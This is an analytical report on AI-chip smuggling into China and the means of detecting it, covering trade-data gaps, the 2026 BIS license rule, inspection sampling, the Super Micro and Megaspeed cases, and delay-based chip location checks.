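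The search succeeded because a customs form listed the chip as an "A100". Analysts can also look for a company that both imports and exports suspicious goods. While assisting a New York Times investigation, C4ADS found a Vietnamese company that appeared to be importing servers from Taiwan marked as containing restricted Nvidia chips. The company had also sent similar hardware elsewhere, but this is weaker evidence than a shipment that names the chip, since the company could have been selling different servers.

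*Covert Compute* also covers the 56 chips that Chinese universities and research institutes bought. Their contracts bundled the chips into purchases worth millions of dollars and went to suppliers without credentials. Serial numbers could link these final purchases to the intermediate shipments in trade records, but customs declarations and procurement notices rarely include them.

### Why trade data found so little

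At $25,000 per chip, the $13.4 million in shipments that C4ADS identified would equal about 540 H100s. Epoch AI estimates with 90 percent confidence that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 equivalents reached China illegally through 2025, with a median estimate of 660,000. The C4ADS shipments would be about 0.2 percent of the low end and 0.08 percent of the median.

The trade data must be missing most of the flow. The estimates may be much too high, but even their low end is more than 500 times what C4ADS found, and prosecutors allege single schemes far larger than all 50 shipments combined. The alleged Earthmade scheme alone would be over 20 times as large.

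Several gaps probably compound to reduce the share of diverted shipments that trade data can reveal. Commercial databases offer shipment records from some countries, including Vietnam and India, but the US government keeps its export filings confidential and many other governments release only totals. Many declarations list the goods as "server" or "computer parts" without naming the chip. Others falsely describe the goods, as the papers for the SANDKYAN boards allegedly did, or give a false destination. Goods that cross a border undeclared leave no customs record.

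Suppose that a tenth of smuggled chips pass through countries whose records analysts can obtain, a tenth of those records name the chip, and 8 percent of those also give China or Hong Kong as the next stop. These figures are invented, but they would leave:

0.10 × 0.10 × 0.08 = 0.0008, or 0.08 percent

That happens to match C4ADS's share of the median estimate. With slightly different figures, the same 50 shipments would fit a total several times larger or smaller, so the shipments are very weak evidence of the trade's size. C4ADS reasonably argues that finding such cases in open records at all indicates a wider problem, but that problem could be almost any size.

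The search is probably also biased toward small and careless traders, since someone moving a thousand servers has more reason to keep "H100" off the form than someone selling one. Imports that look lawful are easy to see. The same study puts the Nvidia hardware that Megaspeed imported between 2022 and 2025 at $4.6 billion, over 300 times the value of the 50 shipments, but the import records don't show whether any of it was re-exported.

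### The license requirement for five countries

The November 2026 rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security addresses the first leg of the journey. It now requires companies to get a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within any of those countries. *AI Chip Smuggling into China*, an early study from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, had already recommended licenses for key third countries.

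The rule took effect on November 19, with a conditional 30-day allowance for some shipments already on their way. The exception for American buyers, whose purchases the supplier must report, also covers foreign companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States.

This lets an officer identify an illegal shipment from accurate paperwork. If the 27 Earthmade servers left Los Angeles for Kuala Lumpur today, the packing list would show controlled chips, and exporting them to Malaysia would require a license. Without a license or an American buyer, the shipment would be illegal before it took off, so officers would no longer have to guess what might happen to the servers in Malaysia.

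The rule also creates a new record. License applications name the buyer, end user and quantity, and the reports cover American companies. Together they should give BIS a nearly complete list of the controlled chips that lawfully enter the five countries, including names that inspectors can follow up. If a Malaysian company that had never appeared on the list began exporting such chips, it would have to explain where it got them.

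To use the list this way, BIS would need import and re-export data from the five governments. Importers could give their license number on the customs declaration, since ordinary customs codes would not be enough. C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) calls for closer coordination between BIS and trusted trade partners, especially in Southeast Asia. AsiaOne's *US chip export control* (2026) reports that Singapore is discussing the rule's scope with Washington and seeking "trusted access" for its companies. Singapore therefore has a reason to share records, although it has not promised to.

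The exception for American companies may be a weak point. Janford Realtor and Hao Global were both American companies, and a front company in the United States might try to qualify. The exporter's report would create a record of the sale, but no official has to approve the sale first. The rule also doesn't address goods falsely labeled as "adapters" and shipped to Canada.

### Whether the routes will move

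Critics of country-specific rules argue that smugglers will go elsewhere. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) questions the choice of countries, the cost of compliance and BIS's capacity to enforce the rule.

Good evidence supports the first concern, and some networks would not even need to find a new route. The rule covers Malaysia but not Vietnam or India, the other two transit countries in C4ADS's data. The relabeled Gatekeeper boards allegedly went to Canada, and the Keelung servers started in Taiwan.

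BIS responds that the list can grow, because the rule lets the Commerce Secretary add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. The rule also warns that governments that tolerate evasion could face consequences such as import restrictions, new license requirements or a lower status in the US export control system. Foreign companies and individuals involved could be added to the Entity List or face temporary export bans.

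Those threats may well make governments more cooperative, but they work slowly. Officials have to notice a new route, gather evidence and agree on a response, while a small trader can find a freight company in another country within days. People smuggling only a few servers will probably adapt without much trouble.

Large networks have a harder task because their orders need a believable destination. Malaysia and Singapore have many data centers, so an order for 1,000 servers there looks normal. A competent seller would notice the same order for a country with hardly any. India is a more plausible alternative because its data center industry is large, so its absence from the list is a bigger gap than a small country's would be.

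More licenses also mean more work for BIS, which has had a steady exodus of employees since the start of 2025, according to The Wire China. If its staff approve applications after checking only that the forms are complete, a front company with convincing papers will get a license, as the buyers of pressure gauges for Iran did. Reviewing every application carefully could delay honest customers for months. BIS could reduce the burden by concentrating on large orders from new companies.

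## Inspections and inventory counts at the declared site

A license application or end-user certificate names the building where the servers are supposed to run, so someone can visit and look for them. A visit by US officials is called an end-use check.

A thorough inspection confirms that the chips on the seller's list are in the stated building and that they work. Serial numbers tie the hardware to a particular sale, and turning a server on shows that it isn't an empty case. The inspection's findings hold only for the day of the visit, and they don't show who is using the chips over a network.

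### An end-use check, step by step

BIS could do these inspections itself or leave them to auditors it has approved. Avellar and Grunewald set out roughly this procedure for a data center:

1. Before the visit, the company sends its export license, end-use statement, shipping and receiving logs, a map of the racks and an inventory with serial numbers. It also names the staff who will accompany the inspectors.
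2. On arrival, the inspectors check the credentials of the people they meet against those names.
3. They count the chips and compare a random sample of serial numbers with BIS's records.
4. They test equipment to see whether it works, and examine the labels for signs of tampering.
5. They take photographs that record the time and location.
6. They write a report on any discrepancies, the company's explanations and what should happen next.

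Comparing an inspector's count with BIS's records has limited value because license applications and export filings show how many chips a company has received in total, which may differ from what it holds now. If a company bought 500 servers and lawfully resold 100, an inspector would find 100 fewer than the records show. The general record-keeping rules don't require inventory logs. Only data centers in BIS's Validated End User program, which approves certain sites in advance, must keep them and report twice a year. Extending these requirements to every large foreign buyer would cost little and make the other steps much more useful.

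Even without a list, inspectors have good reason to investigate if a company has bought thousands of servers and its building could hold only a few hundred.

### How many servers to check

Inspectors don't need to read every label. Suppose that a share *f* of the servers is missing and an inspector asks to see *n* of them, chosen at random. Each request has a 1 − *f* chance of landing on a server that is still there, so the chance of finding at least one missing is:

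1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

For a large gap and a small one, this gives:

- 37 percent missing, 10 checks: 1 − 0.63¹⁰ = 99 percent
- 2 percent missing, 150 checks: 1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰ = 95 percent

The number of checks needed depends on the share of hardware missing and hardly at all on the size of the site. If each check took five minutes, 150 checks would take 12.5 hours, or less than a day for two inspectors.

A modest theft from a very large fleet is harder to find. For example, 125 missing servers (1,000 H100e) are 0.7 percent of a fleet of 17,000, so an inspector would need to check about 400 servers for a 95 percent chance of noticing the theft.

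The formula works only if the inspector draws the sample from the seller's list of what it shipped. An inspector who picks servers from the racks will never pick a missing one. The sample should also consist of servers rather than individual chips, because the eight chips in a server usually move together and checking all eight reveals little more than checking one.

The inspector must also recognize when the company has presented something else in place of a missing server. If the probability of recognizing this is *d*, the formula becomes 1 − (1 − fd)ⁿ. Suppose the company has replaced every server with a convincing replica. An inspector who only reads labels may have a *d* of zero, and would then find nothing even in 2,000 checks. If the inspector instead uses a test that exposes a replica 30 percent of the time, ten checks have a 97 percent chance of exposing at least one (1 − 0.7¹⁰).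 Testing a few servers this way is therefore far more effective against replicas than reading every label.

### Video checks and requests to return a chip

Travel is expensive, so Avellar and Grunewald also consider ways to check hardware from a distance. They rate each method's effectiveness and how much access it needs:

| Method | Effectiveness | Access needed | Already in use? |
|---|---|---|---|
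| Tracing export documents | Low | Not invasive | Partly |
| On-site inspection | High | Invasive | Yes |
| Video from fixed cameras | Medium | Relatively invasive, for setup only | Partly |
| Video walkthrough directed by an auditor | Medium | Relatively invasive | Partly |
| Random return requests | High | Relatively invasive | No |

Arms control inspectors have used fixed cameras before. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, keeps its cameras in containers that reveal tampering. United Nations inspectors in Iraq installed remote-controlled cameras at missile engine test stands. In a data center, each camera would sit in view of another, so anyone interfering with one would be recorded by the other. Each camera would also carry a digital certificate to prove that the footage came from that device.

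In a walkthrough, an employee carries a camera where the auditor directs. The auditor might ask the employee to open a particular rack or hold up a code the auditor has just supplied. These unpredictable requests are meant to defeat recorded or AI-generated video, which Avellar and Grunewald treat as a serious threat. The equipment isn't quite ready. They identify one commercial camera that seems suitable, but couldn't confirm that it stamps its footage with the time and location.

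A medium rating for video seems fair if the auditor insists on seeing servers run, because even authentic live video of boxes in a warehouse would prove almost nothing.

Return requests would let officials check the chips themselves instead of a picture. BIS would pick serial numbers at random from a central registry and ask the owner to send those chips to a nearby US embassy, consulate or commercial office, perhaps within 24 to 48 hours. Staff there would verify the chips and send them back. A late or missing chip would lead to an investigation. A diverted chip could still be flown in from southern China before the deadline, so the proposal would also have owners use an established carrier such as FedEx or DHL.

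Avellar and Grunewald argue that this would be a small burden because data centers already replace faulty chips. They cite a study of 1,056 A100s and H100s at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications, where staff replaced about 0.45 percent a year. That argument works better for large owners than for small ones:

- 136,000 chips: about 610 ordinary replacements a year, so 150 return requests would add a quarter
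- 1,000 chips: 4 or 5 ordinary replacements a year, so 10 return requests would triple the total

Even for the smaller owner, ten requests affect only 1 percent of its chips, and BIS could lend replacements from a reserve. The larger obstacle is that BIS has no registry to draw from. A complete registry would need information from resellers and foreign governments. Embassies would also need secure storage and staff who can recognize a substituted chip. Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting in a few high-risk places, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

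### The replicas in the Super Micro case

Prosecutors in the Super Micro case describe an elaborate attempt to pass both a company audit and a government inspection. Most of the following account is still allegation.

Wally Liaw was a co-founder, board member and senior vice president of Super Micro. Steven Chang was general manager of its Taiwan office, and Willy Sun was an outside broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer". According to the Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, Liaw and Chang directed executives of a Southeast Asian business, "Company-1", to order servers as if for its own use. Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. Many went from the United States to Super Micro's facilities in Taiwan and then to Company-1, which had a logistics company repack them in unmarked boxes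 for shipment to China.

Super Micro's compliance staff noticed the growing orders, put shipments on hold and began audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), an analysis of the March indictment. Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to lift the holds. Chang also allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases that made it look as though Company-1 had enough data center space for its purchases.

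In August 2025 the company audited a warehouse that Company-1 had rented. EconoTimes reports that the compliance team recorded 2,107 servers. Prosecutors allege that the real servers had already gone to China and that the team counted non-working replicas. One auditor was allegedly elsewhere, at entertainment that Company-1 had paid for. KION, a California television station, reports that Sun gave him photographs and videos of the staged servers.

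The Commerce Department then arranged its own inspection for December 2025. On December 18, a surveillance camera allegedly recorded Sun and another broker loosening serial number stickers with a hair dryer and moving them onto replicas and boxes. During the inspection, Sun allegedly posed as an assistant from Company-1's law firm and answered questions.

It isn't clear whether the replicas fooled the government. Officials may have suspected Company-1 before they entered the warehouse, since Attorney General Todd Blanche said on December 8, 2026, that the investigation had been running for over a year (Scribner, 2026, *DOJ alleges new Megaspeed ties to Nvidia chip smuggling scheme*). The company audit is better evidence that replicas can work, because it produced a recorded count.

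After the charges in March 2026, Super Micro, which is not a defendant, said the three men had deceived it. It cut ties with them, and its independent directors opened an investigation. Nvidia called the enforcement mechanisms "rigorous and effective" in a statement quoted in CRN's *Supermicro Co-Founder, Two Others Charged In Alleged Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Operation*. That claim is hard to reconcile with the alleged sale of $2.5 billion of servers before anyone faced charges.

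Sun's plea agreement of November 12, 2026, covers four counts and requires him to give information and testimony if prosecutors ask. A court will sentence him in September 2027. The plea establishes his guilt on those counts but doesn't prove the case against anyone else. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is due in court in May 2027, while Chang is still at large.

On December 8, prosecutors added a fourth man, Shuwei "Sam" Shao, a Chinese citizen whom they describe as a fugitive. They allege that he paid for servers, coordinated their shipment to China and used his own companies to hide that the orders were for Megaspeed and customers in China. The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026) adds that one of Shao's companies allegedly develops components for Chinese missile and radar systems.

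### What would have exposed the replicas

The simplest test was to plug in one of the boxes. A replica that doesn't work can't start up, report its hardware or run a short calculation. A warehouse may not have a suitable power supply, but the auditors could have chosen ten boxes and had them taken to a data center. If all 2,107 were replicas, testing one would have been enough. A running chip can also prove its identity cryptographically, which is much harder to fake than a sticker.

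Keeping the servers in a warehouse was itself a warning sign, because idle servers are expensive. At about $250,000 each, 2,107 servers would be worth some $527 million, and a buyer that wrote them off over five years would lose almost $290,000 for every day they sat in boxes. Delays in finishing a data center can explain some storage, but an auditor should at least ask to see the unfinished building.

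The count also looked incomplete. Company-1 bought an estimated 10,000 servers over two years, so even if all 2,107 servers counted were genuine, they would make up only about a fifth of the total. The auditors needed to know where the rest were.

The leases invited another test, of whether the sites had enough electricity. If all 2,107 were H100 servers:

- Servers: 2,107 × 10.2 kW = 21.5 MW
- With cooling and other overhead: 21.5 × 1.5 = 32 MW

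If the servers were all B200 systems at 14.3 kW each, they would need about 45 MW in total. A site without tens of megawatts of supply can't be running them, regardless of its lease. The auditor could confirm the supply with the landlord and the local utility instead of relying on the customer's documents.

A utility bill provides a similar check. A site drawing 32 MW for a month uses about 23,000 MWh, which would cost $2.3 million at 10 cents per kWh. Servers draw less when idle, so a somewhat low bill would not prove diversion. A bill for $50,000 would rule out anything close to full use.

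The power test can show that servers aren't running at a site, but it can't confirm that they are, because other machines may be using the electricity. It also couldn't disprove a false claim by Company-1 that all its servers were in storage. The test would still be useful in that case, because the company would have to admit that it had bought $527 million of equipment it couldn't use.

These tests required only existing technology and an auditor who was on site, had no stake in the sale and was willing to open a box. The alleged impersonation suggests the same lack of scrutiny, since one phone call to the law firm would have been enough to check Sun's credentials.

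### The missing chips at Megaspeed

The Megaspeed case began with a gap between the company's imports and Nvidia's count. According to figures Epoch AI quotes, Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 GPUs by November 2025, but Nvidia found the equivalent of about 86,000, leaving 37 percent missing.

A gap of that size is hard to explain by equipment failure. At the supercomputing study's replacement rate of 0.45 percent a year, faults would account for a few hundred chips annually.

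The date of the count could explain more of the gap. Megaspeed imported about 4,000 to 5,000 GPUs a month on average, so a count made several months before November 2025 would miss tens of thousands that arrived later. Other chips might have been in storage, on their way to a site or lawfully resold. Each explanation can be tested, because Megaspeed should be able to show chips with specific serial numbers at a particular place.

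If Megaspeed claimed that the missing chips were in use somewhere else, the power test would apply to them too. Epoch AI assumes that 80 percent were B200s. If the others were H100s and all were in eight-chip servers, the calculation would be:

- Servers: 5,000 × 14.3 kW + 1,250 × 10.2 kW = 84 MW
- With cooling: 84 × 1.5 = 126 MW

Megaspeed would have to name one very large data center, or several smaller ones, with that much power.

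In 2025 Nvidia told reporters that its own inquiry had found no reason to believe Megaspeed had diverted chips, and Megaspeed said it followed US export rules. Nvidia has since put Megaspeed on a do-not-ship list, according to *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed* (Oreskovic, 2026). Fortune reported on December 3, 2026, that Jensen Huang said the reason was that Megaspeed had refused to open some boxes.

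That refusal was probably more informative than the count. A customer with real servers has little to lose by opening a box. Nvidia could stop supplying a customer that refused, without proving where the hardware had gone. But the count was already public in late 2025, and by then Megaspeed had received all 136,000 GPUs.

Nvidia was also poorly placed to judge Megaspeed. Huang has acknowledged a romantic relationship with a former Megaspeed executive who led that company until 2025, and testified that the relationship continued after Nvidia stopped shipments. The Justice Department has said it has no evidence that he broke the law.

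In Indonesia, police raided a Megaspeed subsidiary in early 2026 after the FBI asked for help tracing Nvidia chips. They found empty server racks and no GPUs (Soeriaatmadja, 2026, *Indonesian police find empty server racks during raid on Megaspeed subsidiary*). The empty racks suggested that no one had ever installed the hardware there, but they would look the same if someone had removed the servers. Power bills from earlier months might show which happened.

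The December indictment is the US government's firmest accusation so far that Megaspeed took part in smuggling, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Chinese CEO Working on Behalf of Megaspeed Diverted Nvidia Chips to China* (2026). The Justice Department's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) names Shao, Liaw and Chang as defendants, but not Megaspeed. No court has ruled on the allegations.

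The new charges also mean that Epoch AI's April estimates may count some chips twice. Epoch treated Megaspeed and Company-1 as separate businesses with different suppliers and added their figures, about 111,000 and 141,000 H100e. Together they make up almost 90 percent of the alleged diversion in its table. But prosecutors now say that the men in the Super Micro case were diverting servers for Megaspeed. The public accounts don't show how many chips were counted twice, if any.

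### Data centers that pass an inspection and then disappear

Smugglers can also pass an inspection without replicas by keeping the real servers in place until the inspector has seen them. In December 2025 The Information, citing unnamed sources, reported that smugglers had installed servers in data centers outside China, waited for Nvidia or a server maker to inspect them, then dismantled the sites and sent the hardware to China. According to the report, the Chinese AI company DeepSeek was using the chips. Nvidia replied that it had seen nothing to substantiate these "phantom" data centers and considered the idea far-fetched, but that it followed up every tip.

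Nvidia's denial deserves some weight, because there is much less public evidence for this method than for the replicas. None of the court cases described here involves a data center that was dismantled after an inspection. Still, the method is not especially difficult. Technicians routinely install and remove eight-chip servers, and 300 of these servers packed for shipping weigh under 60 tonnes.

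In another case, chips were allegedly diverted even though Nvidia's staff were due to visit the site. William, a pseudonymous broker in Epoch AI's collection, arranged a $120 million order for a Chinese electrical appliance company. The order was large enough to require an on-site inspection by Nvidia, which wanted to make sure the equipment was properly installed. Epoch AI counts all 2,400 chips as diverted. An engineer checking that servers are wired correctly may have no reason to ask whether they will be moved later.

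A larger sample wouldn't help against this method, because every server is present on the day of the inspection. How long the removal stays hidden depends on how soon the next check comes and whether the owner can predict it. Once a site is empty, a request for a single server will expose the removal, so an owner who receives one random return request a month could hide it for only about a month. With one visit a year, always by appointment, the owner could hide it for most of a year. In both cases the check would reveal the diversion after the servers had gone, but it could stop the next order.

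### Who would do the inspecting

BIS is small for this job. Its budget was about $191 million in fiscal year 2025, and the Trump administration has asked for $450 million for 2027. Even the larger figure is less than the value of the servers allegedly sent to China in three weeks in the Super Micro case. Avellar and Grunewald think the requested budget would not fully close the gap in BIS's resources, and they also see outdated technology as a problem.

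A 2023 study by Tim Fist and Erich Grunewald for the Center for a New American Security found that the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had only one export control officer for Southeast Asia and Australasia. In the early 2020s, BIS made a little over 1,000 end-use checks a year worldwide, across all controlled products. If a tenth of those checks went to AI chips, BIS could visit about 100 sites a year. That might cover the largest buyers in Southeast Asia once a year, leaving very little for return visits or small resellers.

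Avellar and Grunewald conclude that private companies will have to do much of the checking, either as exporters inspecting their own customers or as independent auditors approved by BIS. The numbers support this conclusion, but the Super Micro case shows the danger of relying on private audits. The first check that the replicas allegedly passed was a private audit, and prosecutors say that a senior employee of the seller helped choose the auditor. Approved auditors would be an improvement only if the seller's sales staff had no say in choosing them. BIS could assign auditors at random and repeat a small share of their inspections itself to deter dishonest ones.

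The cheapest arrangement would probably be to use return requests or signal checks for most sites and visit only those that fail. A hundred well-chosen inspections a year could be quite effective against large buyers, who place few orders and need conspicuous buildings, but would be almost useless against dealers who sell a few dozen chips at a time.

### Iraq's undeclared program

All these methods start from a declared site, an approach that failed badly in Iraq in the 1980s. Iraq had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and IAEA inspectors regularly visited its main nuclear research center, at Tuwaitha near Baghdad, to verify the material it had reported. Meanwhile, Iraq was trying to enrich uranium for a bomb in undeclared buildings, some of them at Tuwaitha itself. Inspectors uncovered the program only in 1991, when they gained much wider powers after Iraq's defeat in the Gulf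 War.

Avellar and Grunewald attribute part of that failure to the IAEA's reliance on mechanical checks of individual facilities. The IAEA later began using everything it knew about a country, including its purchases and research, to decide where to look. An export control agency could similarly use payment records, re-export data and tips to choose its targets. An American inspector still couldn't visit an undeclared building in China, where even an ordinary end-use check needs the government's agreement.

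Chip inspectors have one advantage over the IAEA. Iraq had its own uranium and could build some of its enrichment equipment, so a secret site didn't require taking anything from a declared one. By contrast, every B200 in an undeclared building in China was once on Nvidia's books. A complete record of where each chip went would show it missing from its recorded location, but today's records often end with the first buyer.

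## Checking a chip's location by signal delay

Delay-based location verification could confirm a running AI chip's rough location daily, whereas inspectors might visit a large site once a year. It works because no signal travels faster than light. If a chip's reply to a message sent from Singapore gets back there within a few thousandths of a second, the chip can't be in China.

Avellar and Grunewald rate the method as highly effective and its demands on the chip's owner as "not invasive", a combination they give to no other method they review. The rating seems fair for a chip that is switched on and whose owner has to cooperate, but it is much too generous for chips already in China, because nobody can make their new owners take part.

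### How the check works

The method depends on attestation, in which a chip proves its identity. Modern AI chips each hold a unique private key, a secret number they use to sign messages. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that a signature came from that chip, without learning the private key.

A check would go roughly like this:

1. The manufacturer records each chip's public key alongside its serial number.
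2. A trusted "landmark" server at a known location sends the chip a random number and starts a timer.
3. The chip signs the number with its private key and sends back the result.
4. The server stops the timer and checks the signature against the public key.
5. The server converts the round-trip time into a maximum distance.

The number has to be new each time, or someone could record an old answer and replay it from a computer near the server. The signature prevents a closer computer from answering in the chip's place.

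The maximum distance is:

distance ≤ signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

The formula divides by 2 because the signal has to travel there and back.

Light travels about 300 km per millisecond (ms) in a vacuum, which sets a strict limit on how far a signal can travel in a given time. In ordinary optical fiber, light travels only about 200 km per ms. Using the fiber speed gives a tighter and usually more realistic limit, but it assumes that the signal went through ordinary fiber all the way. Radio links and some newer cables are faster.

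### A server declared in Malaysia

Suppose a company says its servers are in Johor, in southern Malaysia, about 30 km from a landmark server in Singapore. They are actually in Shenzhen, in southern China, about 2,600 km from Singapore. The shortest possible round trips are:

- Johor, through fiber: 2 × 30 ÷ 200 = 0.3 ms
- Shenzhen, through fiber: 2 × 2,600 ÷ 200 = 26 ms
- Shenzhen, at the speed of light in a vacuum: 2 × 2,600 ÷ 300 = 17 ms

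Real answers take longer because cables don't run in straight lines, network equipment adds delays, and the chip takes time to sign its answer. The table shows what different answers to the Singapore server could show about the chip's location.

| Round-trip time | Maximum distance, strict | Maximum distance, fiber | Could the chip be in Shenzhen? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 ms | 300 km | 200 km | No |
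| 10 ms | 1,500 km | 1,000 km | No |
| 20 ms | 3,000 km | 2,000 km | Only over a link faster than ordinary fiber |
| 40 ms | 6,000 km | 4,000 km | Yes |

The nearest large part of China to Singapore is the island of Hainan, almost 2,000 km away. An answer within 13 ms therefore rules out Hainan and the Chinese mainland, even on the strict limit. A server in Johor should easily answer in that time unless signing is slow. If signing took 5 ms, the server would still have more than 7 ms to spare.

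The method has much less margin near the Chinese border. Hanoi, Vietnam, is less than 150 km from China, so a chip there would have to answer a landmark in the same city within about 0.9 ms to rule out a location across the border. Five milliseconds of signing time would make that impossible. The server could subtract a fixed allowance for signing, but only if the manufacturer were sure that nobody could make the chip sign faster.

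Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology puts the method's accuracy at about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). A signal in fiber travels that distance and back in about 0.3 ms, so this accuracy requires a landmark very close to the chip and almost no other delay. Even then, the method could not reliably distinguish neighboring data centers, or Singapore from Johor. But an export control agency mostly needs to tell Malaysia from China, which it could do even with an error of several hundred kilometers.

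### Slow answers and silence

A fast response is strong evidence that a chip is nearby, but a slow one is not evidence that it is far away, because a 40 ms response could come from Shenzhen or from a server in Johor with a badly routed connection.

A landmark in Hong Kong could in principle provide positive evidence of diversion. If a chip sold to a Malaysian company answered it within 2 ms, the chip would have to be within 300 km of Hong Kong, and no part of Malaysia is that close. But the owner of a diverted chip has no reason to let it answer a server there, and could delay the answer. Investigators can usually only confirm that honest owners' chips are where they should be, and then look into the rest.

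A chip's failure to respond is very weak evidence of diversion on its own, because a chip can't respond from a crate, in a warehouse or on a network with no outside connection. For a missing response to be informative, the authorities need a rule requiring owners to have their chips respond, and a register of which chips should respond and from where. BIS's new licenses for five countries could supply part of that register.

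With both in place, the check would be quite powerful. Suppose a register lists 10,000 chips at a Malaysian site, and each has to answer once a week. At the supercomputing study's replacement rate of 0.45 percent a year, about 45 would fail permanently each year, or roughly one a week. If 1,000 chips stopped answering for a month, the company would have to explain why. It would also have to explain slow answers, as long as the rule required chips to answer fast enough to show they weren't in China.

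The rule would also need a deadline for switching on new chips, and the Super Micro case shows how much depends on its length. At a steady rate, the front company's alleged purchases in the first 90 days would be:

$2.5 billion × 90 ÷ 730 = $310 million

With a 90-day deadline, the company could have bought $310 million of servers before the first ones were overdue. That would have been a serious loss, but Nvidia could then have stopped supplying the other 88 percent. The non-working replicas in the warehouse would not have helped the company, because a replica can't sign anything. Real servers left in their boxes would also have failed to respond, so someone would still have had to inspect them.

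As with any location check, a pass doesn't show who controls or rents the chips.

### Stolen keys, compromised servers and altered networks

The calculation holds only if the private key stays inside the chip. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* identifies key extraction as the main security problem, because someone with the key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else. It concludes that on-chip location checks probably need better protection against tampering than current chips have.

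How much key extraction matters depends on the time and money it takes per chip. Each chip has its own key, so a network diverting 80,000 chips would have to extract 80,000 keys. If each extraction takes weeks in a specialized laboratory, large-scale diversion by this method would be impractical. A design flaw that made extraction quick and cheap would be much more serious, since it could undermine the check for a whole generation of chips.

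The landmark servers are another weak point, because someone who controlled one could falsify its measurements however secure the chip was. Avellar and Grunewald expect chip manufacturers to run these servers, which is practical but means Nvidia would be checking its own customers. BIS could reduce both risks by running some landmarks itself and comparing the results.

Avellar and Grunewald also warn that an owner could add network delay to obscure a chip's location or use very fast connections to make it seem closer. Added delay can't produce a false pass, because it only makes the chip look farther away. Fast connections can produce one if the verifier bases its threshold on typical internet delays, but they can't get a chip in Shenzhen past a 13 ms limit in Singapore, since even light needs 17 ms. A verifier that can deploy enough landmarks should therefore use the strict limit.

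The proposed defenses are a central register that ties each chip to a particular place and a dense network of landmarks near high-risk countries. More landmarks shorten the response times of honest owners' chips, so the verifier can set stricter time limits without failing as many of those owners.

### The prototype and the cost

Developers have already built a rudimentary version for the H100, according to Avellar and Grunewald. This is good evidence that the basic exchange works on a chip that smugglers have moved in large numbers, but weak evidence of how the method would perform across thousands of chips behind company firewalls or against an owner trying to defeat it.

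There doesn't seem to be a published 2026 field test of accuracy at known sites. Such a test would need to report how often chips in permitted places failed the check and how often chips in the wrong place passed. If 2 percent of chips in permitted places failed each week, a register of a million such chips would produce 20,000 false alarms a week, far more than BIS could investigate individually. Most would probably come from a few sites with poor connections, and adding a landmark near those sites might fix the problem.

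Cost is unlikely to be an obstacle. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of under $1 million to develop the firmware, the low-level software that controls the chip, and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the landmark servers. The upper figure is the price of 500 H100s at $25,000 each, or $12.50 per chip each year if spread over a million exported chips. These estimates don't appear to include investigating chips that fail the location check, which could easily cost more than the servers.

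### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia announced its own monitoring software in December 2025. It was optional at first and let customers see their chips' locations on a dashboard. Nvidia said the software had no remote "kill switch", according to a report carried by MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange.

The software, now called Fleet Intelligence, is free and open-source. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reports that a May 2026 company blog post described using it to view a customer's chips around the world, monitor their health and verify their integrity through cryptography. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the software assesses location from communication delays and server telemetry. Telemetry is data a machine collects about itself, so it deserves less trust than a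 delay measured by an outside server.

On November 30, 2026, Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States to use the software. Neoclouds are companies whose main business is renting out AI chips. Nvidia had reportedly already begun to make monitoring a condition of official partner status for cloud providers in Southeast Asia (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*).

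This is a real change, because Megaspeed was a Singaporean cloud company and would presumably have had to comply. But the announcement left out many details that would determine its effect. Voltgrid News notes that Nvidia gave no start date, list of covered chips or penalty for refusing. Nvidia also didn't say whether BIS would get the data outside an audit.

The software covers more than 100,000 chips, while Megaspeed alone imported at least 136,000. Voltgrid News also reports that Nvidia supports the signed attestation only on its Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. That would exclude the H100 and H200, although the H100 prototype suggests older hardware could support at least a basic check.

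A rule for foreign cloud providers would not have applied to American buyers such as Janford Realtor. To cover them, Nvidia would have to build the check into every chip and follow up on any that never responded, whoever bought them.

Some sellers may welcome the software if it makes licenses easier to get. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, an Illinois company with a hub in Malaysia, told Martin that his company would adopt it for that reason, but he worried that the new compliance requirements would slow sales to honest customers. BIS could use this incentive now by making regular location checks a condition of its licenses for Malaysia and the other four countries.

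### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would require some form of tracking. Members of Congress introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it unanimously in March 2026.

On December 3, 2026, Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach the Act and two other export control bills to the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. According to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the plan needed. As of December 4, the Act was close to becoming law, but the final text was still to come.

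The Act would not necessarily require delay-based checks. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a critical blog post, quotes the committee's version, which lets the Commerce Department choose among about four kinds of mechanism. One is a periodic audit or inventory at the buyer's site, so Commerce could satisfy the Act with inspections much like today's.

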